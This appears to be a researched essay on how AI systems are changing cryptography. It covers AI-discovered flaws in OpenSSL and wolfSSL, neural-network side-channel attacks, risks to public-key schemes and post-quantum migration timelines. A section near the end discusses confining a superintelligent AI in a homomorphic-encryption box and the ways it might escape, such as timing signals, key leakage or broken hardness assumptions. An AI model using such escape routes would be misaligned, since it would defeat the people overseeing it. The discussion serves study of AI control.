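A much larger set followed in January. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, describes twelve flaws, of which OpenSSL rated one High, one Moderate and ten Low. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's statement that its AI system discovered all twelve. The advisory credits AISLE's researchers by name but doesn't mention AI, so the claim that AI found the flaws relies on AISLE's own statement. Someone outside AISLE also independently reported the Moderate flaw.

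The High-severity flaw resembled Heartbleed. An encrypted email can carry a starting value for the cipher, and OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fitted. A sender who didn't know any key could overwrite the neighbouring memory and perhaps run their own code on the recipient's machine. AISLE reported the flaw on 14 December, and OpenSSL released the fix 44 days later.

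Two of the Low-rated flaws could leave data unprotected even though the algorithm was sound. One rarely used function could leave the last 1 to 15 bytes of a message unencrypted. With certain algorithms, a command-line tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file and reported success. Anyone could then alter the rest, and the same tool would still accept the signature. Most of the other flaws could do little more than crash a program.

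In April AISLE found five of the seven flaws that OpenSSL fixed, all rated Low. Anthropic also reported one of the five, 63 days after AISLE did. Fort says AISLE wrote the fix, while OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits researchers from both companies. Since two teams found the same bug within ten weeks, an attacker with similar tools could probably have found it too.

OpenSSL (2026) announced another High-severity flaw on 9 June, in which a specially made signed message could corrupt memory when a program checked the signature. Anthropic lists it among the flaws found with Claude models and rates it critical. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that OpenSSL credited half a dozen of that month's flaws to Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, and that some of the Low-rated ones could expose private keys or allow forged messages. By SecurityWeek's count, OpenSSL had fixed only one High-severity flaw in all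 of 2025. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, begins with another memory error, rated Moderate, so a year of searching had not found all the flaws.

### Forged certificates

Anthropic published its first results with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, and a final copy checked their reports.

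The model found errors in the most popular cryptographic libraries, in the code for TLS, SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote computers) and AES-GCM (a common way of using AES). Some of the errors would have let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. Anthropic attributes them all to programmers' mistakes in implementing the algorithms.

Carlini and colleagues describe these as logic errors, which automated tools have always had difficulty finding. A memory error often makes a program crash, so a tool can detect it without information about the program's purpose. A program that accepts a forged certificate keeps running normally, so detecting the error requires knowing what the program should have done. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what a program does from what it should do.

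The most serious published example was in wolfSSL, a library used by billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built an attack that could forge certificates, making a fake bank website look genuine to visitors. The library's developers have fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and includes a US government assessment from 21 April that recorded no exploitation.

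OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) gives the same score to a flaw in a smaller library, Botan. Version 3.11.0 treated a certificate as already trusted if its name, and its key label if it had one, matched those of a certificate on its trusted list, but an impostor could copy both.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 13 published records for wolfSSL, two of them for the same bug, and one each for OpenSSL, Botan and three other cryptographic libraries. One wolfSSL function decrypted data without checking the tag that exposes tampering, and another accepted tags that were too short. A forger has almost no chance of guessing a 128-bit tag, but if software accepted a one-byte tag, one guess in 256 would succeed. The flaw in the library libgcrypt was in its code for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method, so switching to post-quantum methods means relying on newer and less tested software.

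### Deep learning and side channels

A chip's power use and timing depend slightly on the data it is processing. In a profiling attack, the attacker measures a similar device with a known key, learns how the measurements relate to that key, and then measures the victim's device to infer its key. Neural networks are well suited to this because the measurements, unlike AES ciphertext, contain patterns they can learn.

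Designers defend against these attacks with masking, which splits each secret value into random pieces and processes them separately, so that no single piece reveals the value. A French team published power measurements from a small chip running masked AES, along with a neural network that needed 1,146 measurements to recover part of the key. In 2020, Gabriel Zaid and colleagues reduced that to 191 with a network that had 17,000 adjustable parameters instead of 67 million.

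In 2022 Elena Dubrova and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm attacked Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, running on a processor with its secrets split into as many as six pieces. Their neural networks recovered individual bits of the hidden 256-bit message with more than 99% accuracy. At 99% accuracy per bit, an attacker would get all 256 bits right only about 8% of the time, compared with 77% at 99.9%, so repeating measurements to remove the last errors helps a lot.

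The attack that some headlines reported as AI cracking Kyber requires power measurements from the device while it handles the message, so it doesn't help someone who has only recorded internet traffic. The attacker also needs a similar device to train a neural network on, and a network trained on one copy of a chip often does worse on another.

### What the defences have stopped and missed

Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs to show that a program matches its specification. For cryptographic code, the proof can also rule out memory errors and show that secrets don't affect which instructions run. Firefox has used verified cryptographic code since 2017. In 2022 Nicky Mouha found a memory error in the widely copied official code for the hash function SHA-3, which Python and PHP had used. Python later switched to code from HACL*, a verified library whose proofs exclude that type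 of error.

Verification work also exposed a flaw in Kyber's reference code in 2023, when researchers at the company Cryspen noticed a division whose running time could depend on a secret. Others later used the flaw to recover keys from a small computer in a few hours.

A security proof covers only what it models. Researchers had proved the Wi-Fi handshake secure before KRACK, but the proof didn't model when a device installs its key. In 2024 Antoon Purnal found that a common compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could add a timing leak to Kyber code written to avoid one. A proof about the source code would not have revealed the leak.

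Verified ciphers would also have prevented few of the flaws that AI found in OpenSSL. Only one of the twelve flaws from January was in code that encrypts data. Seven were in code that reads complicated file and message formats, and verified cryptographic libraries mostly leave out such code.

AI can also help fix flaws. Fort says that OpenSSL accepted AISLE's fixes for 10 of the 20 flaws the company found between August 2025 and April 2026. AISLE's researchers wrote or co-wrote at least five of the fixes in January's advisory. The company's system also checks proposed changes to OpenSSL, and Fort says it caught several flaws in 2025 before they reached users.

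Repairs are still falling behind. Anthropic's public count on 22 May, preserved by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 reported flaws in open-source software of all kinds and 97 known fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes. The proportion fixed had doubled to 12%, but the number without a known fix had tripled to about 4,500. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The security company VulnCheck found 18 cases in which developers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it, so others were finding the same bugs.

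A fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Nearly three years after Heartbleed, a scan still found about 200,000 vulnerable devices.

Keeping private keys in separate hardware protects them from bugs that leak a server's memory. Heartbleed could not have exposed a key held in a separate security chip, because the key would never have been in that memory. Hardware security keys can also protect logins from phishing. Google began requiring them in 2017, and said in 2018 that none of its 85,000 employees had since had a work account taken over that way.

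But an attacker who hacks a computer can still use its security chip to sign or decrypt whatever they want, and the chip itself can have flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche showed that an attacker with brief physical access could extract a secret key from some YubiKey login devices by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw was in another Infineon library, and reviewers had missed it in about 80 certification reviews over 14 years.

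### Do attackers usually go round the cipher?

Schneier has argued since 2000 that cryptography is the strong part of a system and that attackers target the other parts. He reasons that longer keys give the defender a lasting advantage. In software security, neither side has a lasting advantage, and a single discovery can suddenly shift the advantage to the other side.

The public record mostly supports him. The underlying cipher remained intact in all eight cases in the table. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that even the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, relied heavily on stolen keys, weakened standards and cooperative companies.

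So far, AI has made it even cheaper to get around the cipher. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on the seven-round AES attack, which nobody can use. It spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a way to crash machines remotely and several dozen other results. Mythos Preview took several hours to find a flaw in another system, FreeBSD, and write a program that gave an outsider complete control of a file server. Someone with that much control can copy any key in the server's memory. Some defences held in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. After several thousand scans, the model had found flaws that outsiders could trigger but had been unable to exploit any of them remotely.

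Schneier's rule has exceptions. The Flame spying software, discovered in 2012, used a new collision attack on the old hash function MD5 to forge a Microsoft certificate, so its makers attacked the mathematics directly. The record is also biased in his favour, because spies who can break a cipher keep quiet about it. Britain kept its wartime success against the German Enigma machine secret until the 1970s.

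Schneier also wrote in June 2026 that AI "isn't advancing cryptography". Eight weeks later, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES. If the unpublished findings about elliptic curves are as serious as the browser makers' reaction suggests, it could become easier to forge a certificate by attacking the mathematics than by finding another bug like the one in wolfSSL.

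## How much more could a superintelligent system do?

Nobody can rule out a complete break of public-key cryptography. No one has proved that factoring, elliptic-curve logarithms or lattice problems are hard. A superintelligent system (a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field) might therefore find fast methods for all of them, though such methods may not exist. A break of a well-designed symmetric cipher such as AES looks much less likely, but that judgement rests on experience rather than proof.

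### More hours on the same problems

The Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post most of their new work, received about 2,300 papers in 2025. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) infers that the field has only a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. The essay argues that AI models could outwork these researchers without being any cleverer, because a model will follow up every possible lead.

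HAWK, which Claude weakened in 60 hours, is the best evidence for this. Green asked Claude to assess the attack, and Cryptography Engineering quotes Claude's answer that "none of the ingredients are exotic". HAWK had seemed stronger than it was partly because nobody had combined the known tools.

The HAWK attack cost roughly $100,000. At that price, a billion dollars would pay for 10,000 such projects, more than four times the number of papers added to the archive in 2025. Many of the projects would duplicate one another, and people would struggle to check the results. Checking the AES attack took two researchers a month. At that rate, checking all 10,000 projects would take nearly 1,700 years of human work.

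Effort also has diminishing returns. For the same money, Claude sped up an attack on seven-round AES, but still nobody can run it. AES had already been through 25 years of public study and, according to Green, a substantial amount of non-public testing by the NSA. Finding much better attacks on AES would probably take new ideas, which a superintelligent system might have and current models mostly lack.

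Green compares working with today's models to wading in a pond where the bottom suddenly drops away, because they are helpful up to a certain point in advanced research and no help beyond it. He can still find that point easily, but he says the models are getting further, and he has measured clear progress over five months on problems he set himself. He sees no evidence yet of a limit to this progress.

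### Attacks that a computer can check

Cryptanalysis suits the way AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so trainers need an automatic test of success. A program can test a model's attack on a cipher by picking a random key, running the attack and checking whether it recovers the key. AI Frontiers points out that trainers can begin with weakened ciphers and raise the difficulty as the model improves. Programming and mathematics also allow automatic checking, and models have improved quickly at both.

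This kind of training should work better for RSA than for AES. RSA numbers can have any length, so a better factoring method would often show up as a shorter running time at 300 or 400 bits, long before it threatened 2,048-bit numbers. But the work needed to attack AES jumps so sharply between six rounds and seven that a model trained only on attacks it could run would stop earning rewards after six rounds, and AES-128 has ten.

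Large quantum attacks can't provide this feedback. In Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Keegan Ryan says such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet.

### If no fast method exists

In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, Doge Protocol (2023) asked NIST's post-quantum mailing list whether cryptographers should prepare for an AI that could break their schemes. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare replied that a much faster solution to a problem may not exist, in which case even a future AI would make no difference.

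That is true however intelligent the AI is, since it can't find an algorithm that doesn't exist. But this protects a cipher only if no fast algorithm for breaking it exists. Mathematicians have proved strong limits for the one-time pad, for searching a black box and for groups whose elements are random labels. For AES, RSA, elliptic curves and ML-KEM, the absence of a fast attack is still a conjecture.

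A fast algorithm could also exist and be very hard to find. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that would eventually use any such algorithm without anyone having to discover it. The method runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks every answer they produce. If some program of ℓ bits can factor a number in T steps, Levin's method factors it in roughly 2^ℓ × T steps. For a one-kilobyte program, 2^ℓ is about 2^8000, so searching blindly for an algorithm is even more hopeless than searching blindly for a key. Mathematicians find algorithms by understanding the problem, which lets them skip nearly all of that search. No theorem establishes how much more of it a superintelligent system could skip.

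### Why public-key methods are more exposed

In a passage that AI Frontiers quotes, Bruce Schneier imagined aliens with enough mathematical theory to break all encryption. He called public-key cryptography "all number theory" and potentially vulnerable to such aliens. He could not imagine them breaking symmetric ciphers, because these are "so much nonlinear muddle" and designers can easily make them more complex or lengthen their keys.

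The essay adds that there are many ways to scramble data thoroughly, and it would be surprising if one technique broke them all. An AI system that broke AES would still have to break whatever replaced it. Public-key methods rely on only a few mathematical structures, so breaking one leaves far fewer alternatives. However, nobody has proved that scrambling data the way AES does is secure.

AI Frontiers also suggests that the failures of public-key schemes may have a common cause: any structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper find it. We would then live in Minicrypt, a world where symmetric ciphers work but public-key encryption doesn't. The essay concedes that showing this would be much harder than breaking one scheme, but says AI has "a real shot" at it.

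The schemes broken so far failed for different reasons, so their failures don't establish a common cause. The evidence since the essay appeared in September is mixed. The November lattice algorithm and the unpublished findings that apparently concern elliptic curves are advances against public-key methods. But The Block reports that Anthropic's other three papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, and NPR reports that a relatively simple change to closely related lattice methods could protect against the new attack. If every suitable structure were weak, further study should eventually find weaknesses in unstructured lattices too.

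Public-key encryption could also become unusable without any general result. According to AI Frontiers, NIST says that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into use. Suppose a scheme lasts 30 years before someone breaks it, and replacing it takes 15. Its users then spend a third of the time on a broken scheme. If better attackers cut the 30 years to five and replacement still takes 15, that share rises to three-quarters.

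### How earlier schemes fell

| Scheme | Published | First public break | Cause or current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES (cipher) | 1977 | 1997, by brute force | 56-bit key; in 1998 a machine costing under $250,000 found one in 56 hours |
| MD5 (hash function) | 1992 | 2004 | New way to control how differences spread through the rounds |
| SHA-1 (hash function) | 1995 | 2005 on paper, 2017 in practice | Extension of the methods used on MD5 |
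| Rainbow (signatures) | 2005 | 2022 | Algebraic structure; a laptop could recover a key in a weekend |
| SIKE (key agreement) | 2011 | 2022 | Extra published data gave away the secret |
| AES (cipher) | 1998 | None | Best attack saves about two bits |
| RSA (encryption and signatures) | 1977 | None at 2,048 bits | Better factoring methods have made shorter keys unsafe |

The date given for SIKE is the date of the method it was based on. SIKE's users followed secret paths between elliptic curves and published where certain points ended up, which turned out to reveal the paths. SC Magazine's *Post-quantum algorithm vulnerable to side channel attacks, researchers* reports that Belgian researchers broke it in just over an hour with decades-old mathematics. Ernst Kani had published the key theorem in 1997 for unrelated reasons, and nobody connected it with this kind of encryption until eleven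 years after the method appeared. A system that knew all of published mathematics well might find such connections much sooner.

The older symmetric ciphers and hash functions failed with more warning. Critics said in 1977 that DES keys were too short. A partial attack on MD5 appeared eight years before the full collision, and the practical attack on SHA-1 came twelve years after the theoretical one. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) names RC4, which dates from 1987, as the last catastrophically broken cipher. The record suggests that attacks on more of AES's rounds would probably come before a full break.

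But the record can't show how long a scheme will last against AI. It measures survival in years of human work, and AI systems might put as many hours into a neglected scheme in one year as people have in twenty. The record also covers only public attacks. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, more than a decade before academics published it.

A scheme's age is not strong evidence of its security either. The McEliece scheme, which relies on error-correcting codes, had survived since 1978. AI Frontiers reports an attack published in August 2026 that, on preliminary estimates, reduces the computation needed to find a key to below NIST's security thresholds. The paper acknowledges help from AI with its proof.

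### Designers have AI too

Cryptographers can use the same models to test a scheme before anyone depends on it. Fluri and colleagues released CryptanalysisBench partly for that purpose, and Anthropic hopes AI will play a crucial role in designing the next generation of schemes. AI already helps with the theory. In July 2026, two teams each used AI to help produce a proof for the same open problem in quantum encryption. According to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, neither paper has been peer reviewed, but two researchers familiar with the subject found the results convincing.

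Designers of symmetric ciphers have the advantage over attackers. Doubling the number of rounds roughly doubles the computation needed for encryption, while a single extra round can multiply the computation needed for the best known attack by billions. Public-key methods have no such simple remedy. Designers can lengthen the keys, but the attack on HAWK showed how quickly that can make a scheme unattractive, and longer keys would be a poor defence against a polynomial-time attack.

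Designers also have to choose an encryption scheme before attackers try to break it. In 2026 they can check it for weaknesses only with the AI models available then, but someone who records an encrypted message today can attack it with a model from 2040. Equal access to AI therefore protects a long-lived secret only if the scheme has a large enough security margin against later systems.

### How the predictions have held up

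Several predictions from the mailing-list discussion that Doge Protocol started can now be checked. Mike Ounsworth, then at the security company Entrust, wrote in 2023 that AI would speed up the discovery of better factoring and lattice algorithms. That now looks right, at least for lattices. He also expected any new algorithms to stay within the bounds in existing security proofs. So far they have, but those proofs only show that a scheme is as hard to break as some underlying problem. The November algorithm doesn't contradict them, even though it solves some of those underlying problems faster in theory.

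Ounsworth doubted that AI could break modern ciphers with much less computation than brute force, because he thought it would need more examples of plaintext and ciphertext than there are atoms on Earth. In 2025 Daniel Apon wrote that learning algorithms would not appreciably solve LWE. Sophie Schmieg of Google agreed and gave a geometric reason. Neural networks learn by taking small steps downhill on a smooth surface, whereas LWE is closely related to problems in number systems where two numbers are "close" if they differ by a multiple of a high power of a prime. She said a hidden link between the two geometries would be extremely surprising.

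No published result contradicts Apon or Schmieg, but their arguments concern networks that learn a secret from data. The advances of 2026 came from language models that read a design and reasoned about it, and neither argument limits what those models can discover. A participant in the same thread had proposed two tests of whether AI had transformed cryptography: designing an algorithm that NIST standardised, or breaking one that NIST had standardised or taken to its final round. Seventeen months later, Claude halved the strength of HAWK, a candidate in NIST's third round. That comes close to meeting the second test, though HAWK's full-size versions are still impractical to attack.

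Experts also disagree about where the November result leads. Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the attack matters only if quantum computers are at least as large as the Earth. He also thinks only such attempts would make us trust cryptography more. Scott Aaronson told NPR that technology might eventually exploit the weakness, given the pace of AI discoveries in mathematics, and described "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography". Both could be right, because a scheme that survives several years of determined AI attacks will deserve more trust than any scheme has now.

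### Using encryption to confine an AI

In 2010 Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, proposed using encryption to contain a superintelligent system. His proposal, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it.

Ordinary RSA can do a small part of this. With the toy key N = 33 and e = 3, the number 2 encrypts to 8 and the number 4 encrypts to 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 17, which is the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Someone can therefore multiply two encrypted numbers without knowing either of them. A fully homomorphic scheme allows both addition and multiplication, which is enough to run any program.

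Christiano's plan has four steps:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's own code and run it, so that everything the AI computes stays encrypted.
2. They let it write one encrypted answer and then destroy it.
3. A simple checking program, also running under encryption, tests the answer. The operators decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether it passed.
4. If it passed, they use the answer. In his main example the answer is the code of a safe AI, which they run under encryption, decrypting only its output.

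Without the secret key, no feasible computation should distinguish the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program. If the AI could detectably affect the outside world before anyone decrypted its answer, observers could tell the two apart, which would break the encryption. The AI is also in a worse position than an ordinary codebreaker, because it never sees the ciphertext or the random numbers used to produce it.

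One reader objected that every cipher so far had failed or would be expected to fail, and asked whether "we were wrong about lattices" would be any consolation after an AI had escaped. Christiano answered that some problems are probably hard for everyone, and that if his assumptions were right, the AI would have no opportunity to outthink him.

Christiano said in the discussion that the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, Craig Gentry's, was conjectured to be secure against quantum computers, but a quantum attack later broke it for the standard choice of lattice. The attack alone would not have freed the AI, which would have been running on an ordinary computer. But it shows the risk of relying on a recent hardness assumption to contain an AI that might be better at mathematics than anyone who had tested the assumption.

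Another reader suggested that the AI could signal by pausing, as if in Morse code. The reply was that it couldn't, because the outside machine performs the same operations whatever the encrypted program does. The computer holding the secret key could still leak it, so the operators would have to isolate that computer from the AI.

Christiano considered the checking program the weakest part. A critic thought people were very unlikely to learn how to check the safety of an AI designed by a hostile one before they could build a safe AI themselves. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that people could also use the box for narrower questions with verifiable answers.

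*FHE can't save us* (2024) estimates that homomorphic encryption increases the computation required by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. An hour's work for the AI would then take between six weeks and 114 years on the same hardware. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) aims to avoid relying on a hard mathematical problem, which would remove the danger that an AI better at mathematics than we are could solve it. Christiano apparently wrote in a later comment that he still thought the cryptography was sound but no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

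## How can encryption be made safer against better attacks?

A longer key is enough for symmetric ciphers, but public-key encryption needs several precautions. Users can combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both, keep spare methods that rely on different mathematics, and build systems that can switch between methods quickly. Governments want most of this work done between 2030 and 2035. The AI companies whose discoveries prompted the US warning of 2 December 2026 are moving their own systems much sooner.

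### Longer keys and more rounds

Designers can strengthen a symmetric cipher with a longer key, which protects against exhaustive search, and with extra rounds, which protect against shortcuts. Both add a lot of security for little extra computation. An eleventh round would add about 10% to the work of encrypting with AES-128, while the difficulty of attacks rises steeply with each round. AES-256 already has a longer key and four more rounds than AES-128. NIST doesn't ask anyone to replace AES. It believes that approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security meet at least the lowest of its five post-quantum categories, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

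Longer RSA keys also help against ordinary computers. Doubling the key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits makes decryption about eight times slower, but by the usual formula it multiplies the work of factoring by about 800 billion. Against a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, the same change multiplies the attacker's work by only about eight. When an attack runs in polynomial time, the attacker's work grows about as fast as the defender's, so a longer key adds little protection.

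ML-KEM has no known attack of that kind at practical sizes, so a larger version still adds a lot of security. Moving from the smallest version to the largest doubles the data exchanged, from 1,568 to 3,136 bytes, and raises the intended security from the level of AES-128 to AES-256. CIRG recommends the highest level each application can support.

### Hybrid key exchange

A hybrid runs an old method and a new one together. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memo from the White House budget office, sets out how this works in TLS 1.3. With X25519MLKEM768, the combination that Google recommends to website operators, it goes as follows:

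1. The browser sends two key shares. One is a 32-byte value for X25519, a Diffie–Hellman exchange on a 256-bit curve, and the other is a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key.
2. The server replies with its own 32-byte value and a 1,088-byte ML-KEM ciphertext that contains a random secret.
3. Each side now has two shared secrets. It joins them and feeds the result into the function that produces the session's keys.

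An attacker who breaks X25519 learns half the input to the function that derives the session keys. The other half is still a 256-bit secret, so the attacker can't compute the keys without breaking ML-KEM too.

The exchange takes 2,336 bytes instead of 64. At ten megabits a second, the extra 2,272 bytes take 1.8 milliseconds to send. The ML-KEM calculations take very roughly 200,000 processor cycles in well-optimised code, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. Few users would notice these delays, since a message already takes about 80 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return. But the browser's first message no longer fits in a single network packet, and some old equipment mishandles messages split across packets.

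Vought calls hybrids "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to weigh the risks before using them. For key exchange, the complaint about resources is weak, because the elliptic-curve part adds only 64 bytes to ML-KEM. The complaint about complexity is stronger, because two methods need more code, and a memory error in either could expose the secrets of both.

Daniel J. Bernstein argues that ML-KEM should always be combined with elliptic-curve cryptography in a hybrid, because so many post-quantum proposals have failed. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports his allegation that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, tried to steer NIST away from hybrids to weaken the result. He points to the NSA's 2013 budget for covertly influencing commercial systems, which shows that the agency had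 done such things but not that it did so here. His engineering argument for hybrids doesn't depend on the allegation.

The elliptic-curve half of a hybrid gives less protection than it used to. A quantum computer would break it, and the unpublished AI findings may already have weakened some 256-bit curves. It still helps if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM but can't break X25519. CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts are based on different mathematics. One option would be to pair ML-KEM with its backup, HQC, which doesn't use lattices. The pair might stay secure even against an attacker who has a quantum computer and can break lattice-based encryption, but HQC would add about 6,700 bytes at its lowest security level.

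### Signatures that need only a hash function

Lamport's one-time signatures, described earlier, rely only on a one-way function. To sign many messages, the signer prepares many sets of secrets, joins their public halves in a tree and publishes only the tree's 32-byte root. The signer computes this root by hashing each pair of neighbouring public halves into one value, then hashing those values in pairs, and so on until one value remains.

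Suppose the tree covers about a million sets, which makes it 20 levels deep. A signature reveals 256 secrets (8,192 bytes) and includes the public values for the 256 secrets that stay hidden (another 8,192 bytes). It also includes 20 neighbouring hashes (640 bytes) so that the recipient can compute the root from that set and check it. The total is about 17 kilobytes. If the signer used the same set for two messages, a forger could combine the revealed secrets to sign a different one.

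SLH-DSA, the hash-based standard that NIST adopted in 2024, refines this design. It has so many sets that the signer can choose among them at random without keeping a record. Its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long, compared with at least 2,420 for ML-DSA and 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. Signing is also slow. Vought recommends it as a fallback that doesn't depend on lattices or codes.

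Cryptocurrency developers are the keenest users, because a forged signature would let a thief spend someone else's coins. The Block reports that the Ethereum Foundation now aims to make its base layer resistant to quantum and AI attacks by mid-2028. Justin Drake, a foundation researcher, called the constants in the November lattice attack impractical but added that "history points to large constants melting". The investor Nic Carter expected designers to abandon lattice signatures for hash-based ones. Zvi rejects that reading, saying it goes beyond anything CIRG or the NSA had advised.

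Hash trees can also make web certificates smaller. Google plans to support Merkle Tree Certificates in Chrome early in 2027. An authority puts a large batch of certificates in one tree, signs the root, and gives each website a short proof that its certificate belongs to the tree. Infobae cites a count of 629 million new certificates in November. If one tree held them all, each proof would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A browser that has fetched the signed root in advance doesn't have to download a large signature on every visit.

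### Spare methods and the ability to switch

Unstructured lattices protect against attacks that exploit the repeating pattern in ML-KEM. According to CIRG, they are less efficient but may offer "fewer avenues for attack". FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, sends 31,000 bytes, which takes 25 milliseconds at ten megabits a second. That delay is a nuisance for a browser opening dozens of connections, but tolerable for an archive or a diplomatic link that has to keep secrets for decades. CIRG recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more public-key methods of diverse designs, even if they are slower.

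A spare algorithm is useful only if people can switch to it. Cryptographic agility means designing a system so that its owners can replace an algorithm without rebuilding the rest of the system. Vought advises agencies to name the algorithm in a settings file instead of in the program, to use libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins, and to make sure key-storage hardware can handle new types of key. The NSA adds that devices need spare memory and processing power, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler told MeriTalk that a test of readiness is how quickly an organisation can respond when recommendations change.

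Flexibility also creates a risk, because if two devices can still use an old method, an interceptor may trick them into choosing it. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could push some browsers and servers into using 512-bit Diffie–Hellman keys, a leftover from US export rules of the 1990s. Adding ML-KEM to a server does little for its security if an attacker can still make it use an older method, so Vought tells agencies to make sure that devices can refuse outdated algorithms.

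### Why secrecy comes first

Someone who records an encrypted conversation today can decrypt it once a method becomes available. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Upgrading the encryption later doesn't protect recorded conversations, because the eavesdropper already has a copy. If a hospital keeps using elliptic-curve key agreement until 2030 and its records must stay private for 30 years, the curve has to resist attack until 2060.

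A signature on a web connection only has to resist forgery while browsers accept the key. An attacker who breaks the key in 2040 can't use it to impersonate a website in 2026. Owners can therefore replace most signature keys later, as long as they finish before attackers can break them.

Some digital signatures need stronger protection now. A device checks its software updates with a public key that the manufacturer may have built permanently into a chip, so a car sold in 2027 with such a key may still depend on it in 2040. The NSA includes these keys among its priorities because owners may be unable to change them after purchase.

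The December findings also weaken the case for leaving signatures until last. The usual schedule assumed the threat was a large quantum computer, which would probably take years of visible engineering to build. A new algorithm for ordinary computers could become a threat as soon as a second group discovers it. Chrome's first emergency change was to reject certificate authorities' P-256 keys, which are used for signatures. The change was urgent because one authority's key can affect millions of sites, according to Avesta Hojjati of the security company Netwrix in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

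Post-quantum key agreement has spread quickly. According to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*, Cloudflare now protects 73% of the human traffic through its network with post-quantum encryption, about twice the share in 2025. The figure doesn't cover signatures, and we can infer little from it about bank mainframes or factory equipment. Browser makers and a few large networks can together upgrade billions of connections, while other systems have to be upgraded one at a time.

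SHA-1's successor became a US standard in 2002, but the main browsers accepted certificates signed with SHA-1 until about the start of 2017, which fits NIST's figure of 10 to 20 years for such changes. Chrome could set a March deadline for P-256, little more than three months away, because certificate authorities can go back to RSA or P-384, which browsers already support.

### What governments have asked for

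The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) set earlier dates for the most sensitive US federal systems. Vought's memo, issued two days later, covered the other federal systems except national security systems, which have their own rules. Britain's dates come from ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

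| Deadline | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Agencies complete pilots and early migrations | Organisations have surveyed their systems and made a first plan |
| End of 2030 | The most sensitive federal systems use post-quantum key agreement | Highest-priority migrations complete |
| End of 2031 | The same systems use post-quantum signatures | |
| 2035 | Remaining federal systems migrate; NIST then disallows RSA and elliptic curves | All systems migrated |

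Under the order, officials must also propose a rule requiring certain contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), NIST says these dates "leave little margin", and congressional auditors found in October that agencies had not prepared adequately.

The National Cyber Director, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in their joint statement of 2 December that they expected the new AI capabilities to spread to criminals and hostile states, and called for faster upgrades. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement contained no timelines or technical requirements. A day later Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to the existing dates, and advised "a measured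 approach" for most others.

OpenAI and Anthropic later said that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

Who should worry depends on how much an attack would cost, which nobody has said publicly. A threat that is neither immediate nor widespread could still be an attack that costs millions of dollars per key. Such an attack would not expose ordinary users' messages, but a government might pay that much to forge certificates for any website.

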